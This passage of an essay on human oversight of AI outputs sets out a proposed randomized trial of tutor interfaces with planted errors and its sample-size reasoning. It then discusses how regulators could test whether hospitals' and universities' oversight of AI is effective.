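None of these studies varied the overseers' incentives. Buçinca and her co-authors offered a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch, but every group had the same chance of winning it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the obstacles to effective oversight. If a hospital measures physicians by the number of messages they answer, they have a reason to accept AI outputs quickly, even on a more engaging screen. Rewarding overseers for each error they report would have the same drawback as a counter of corrections.

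### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing test would randomly assign working experts to different interfaces for several months, plant errors in what they check, and measure both their accuracy and the quality of their work. Each study described so far has only some of these features. The teachers were working experts but each judged only one exercise, and the three-month study of tutors had no control group.

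Choosing the interfaces is the hardest part. If one group has a plain list of marks and the other has filters, confidence scores, shared cases and feedback, the second group may catch more errors simply because the filters point to them. At least three groups would be necessary:

- Tutors in the first group get a plain list with a button for changing marks.
- The second group also gets tools for finding errors, such as filters and confidence scores.
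- The third group gets the same tools, and also features meant to make the work more meaningful, such as contact with colleagues and reports on what their corrections achieved.

Comparing the third group with the second comes closest to isolating engagement, but the comparison is imperfect because colleagues who share cases also tell each other which errors to look for. A stricter test would give all tutors the same screen and vary only whether the university acts on their corrections and tells them it has. The experiment with discarded labels tested a similar idea in simple online work.

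All groups should have to check the same outputs, because otherwise a tutor could miss a planted error by never opening the output that contains it. Tutors who work together should be in the same group, or they will describe the new features to colleagues who don't have them. The researchers should plant errors rarely enough to keep the job realistic and remove any that remain before they reach a student.

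By a rough calculation, the trial would need nearly 190 tutors. This assumes that tutors with the second interface catch 60% of planted errors and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70%. If every result were independent, they would need about 350 planted errors in each group. A tutor who checks 20 marks a week for 24 weeks and meets one planted error every two weeks would see 12, so each group would need about 30 tutors. But some tutors are better than others, so 12 results from one tutor provide less information than 12 results from different tutors. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same tutor, each group would need about 62 tutors. Assigning whole teams to each interface would increase the number further.

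The study would measure tutors' hit rate on the planted errors and their false alarm rate on the correct marks. Experienced graders should also independently mark a random sample of the real outputs, in case tutors learn to spot planted errors but not the AI's own. Comparing the first month with the last would show whether any benefit came from novelty.

The trial should also measure whether the oversight is worth having. Schlicker and colleagues suggest requiring either that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or that they do no worse than the person alone. In their study, physicians using a reliable AI did no better than the AI alone, and physicians using an unreliable AI did worse than physicians without AI. To apply both standards, the researchers would need some marks that tutors give without AI, which would also show any loss of skill.

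To measure work quality, the researchers could ask about the five SMART headings and whether overseers believe their corrections change anything, which the tutors' questionnaire didn't ask. They should also record how many people leave the job.

If the third group found the work more meaningful and had a higher d′ than the second, this would support the claim that more meaningful work leads to better oversight. If only its threshold fell, the features would have made tutors more willing to object, which might or might not be useful. If the third group enjoyed the work more but didn't catch more errors, the university would still have a reason to keep the features, because people's working lives matter in themselves, but it couldn't present them as a safety measure.

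Smaller trials could come first. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a platform for testing AI that handles patients' messages, separate from the live record system. Researchers could plant serious errors there without endangering anyone and drop interfaces that clearly don't work. But physicians may check differently when they know that no patient will read the reply, and a few hours of testing can't show how boredom affects checking over months.

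### What a regulator could test

A regulator judging whether a hospital's or university's oversight is effective faces a similar problem with much less time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. An auditor could work through a checklist that asks, for example, whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor could watch people oversee the system for a set time and measure whether they notice errors and override the right outputs.

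A checklist is easy to use, but an organization can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study would have met several likely requirements, since they knew how accurate the AI had been in validation and were free to disagree with it. Article 14 requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on an AI, but someone can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. Awareness may still have some value, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made laypeople less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

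Testing people directly is more informative than using a checklist, but it requires specialists, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues also ask how often an organization would have to repeat the test, for instance after each AI update or staff change. They suggest combining the approaches by testing people directly when the checklist leaves doubts.

Even a direct test can mislead if it includes too few planted errors. If overseers catch 7 of 10, their true hit rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%, but a regulator would have to pool results from a whole department to get a sample that large. The regulator should also ask about false alarms, because overseers who flag everything would pass a test that counts only caught errors.

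Before setting a pass mark, regulators have to decide what the oversight should achieve. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest level, people take over when the AI fails; at the next, they detect its errors; and at the highest, they and the AI perform better together than either would alone. A hospital could reasonably claim that its physicians provide the first level but not the third, and a regulator could then test that claim.

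Some harms have no agreed measure. Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness can conflict, so a regulator can't just count the unfair outputs that overseers missed. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and organizations could justify their choices after the fact. Small businesses might not know whether they were complying and couldn't afford a department to find out.

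Motivation is even harder to regulate. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, lists the belief that overseers will have "fitting intentions" among the wrong assumptions about human behavior. An inspector can't measure intentions reliably, since overseers whose employer is under investigation have reason to say they are motivated. Working conditions are easier to check. Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible job-design requirement. An inspector could also ask how many outputs each person has to check per hour, whether correcting an output takes longer than accepting it, and what happened to the last 20 corrections.

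Regulators also shouldn't expect individual experts to catch every kind of failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases. A physician who sees ten recordings can easily mistake a failing AI for a run of difficult patients, but a hospital that compares the AI's results with later diagnoses for all its patients is much more likely to notice the problem. Physicians' disagreements with the AI would be useful evidence in that comparison if physicians record their own opinions before seeing the AI's, and the hospital keeps those opinions even when physicians change their minds.
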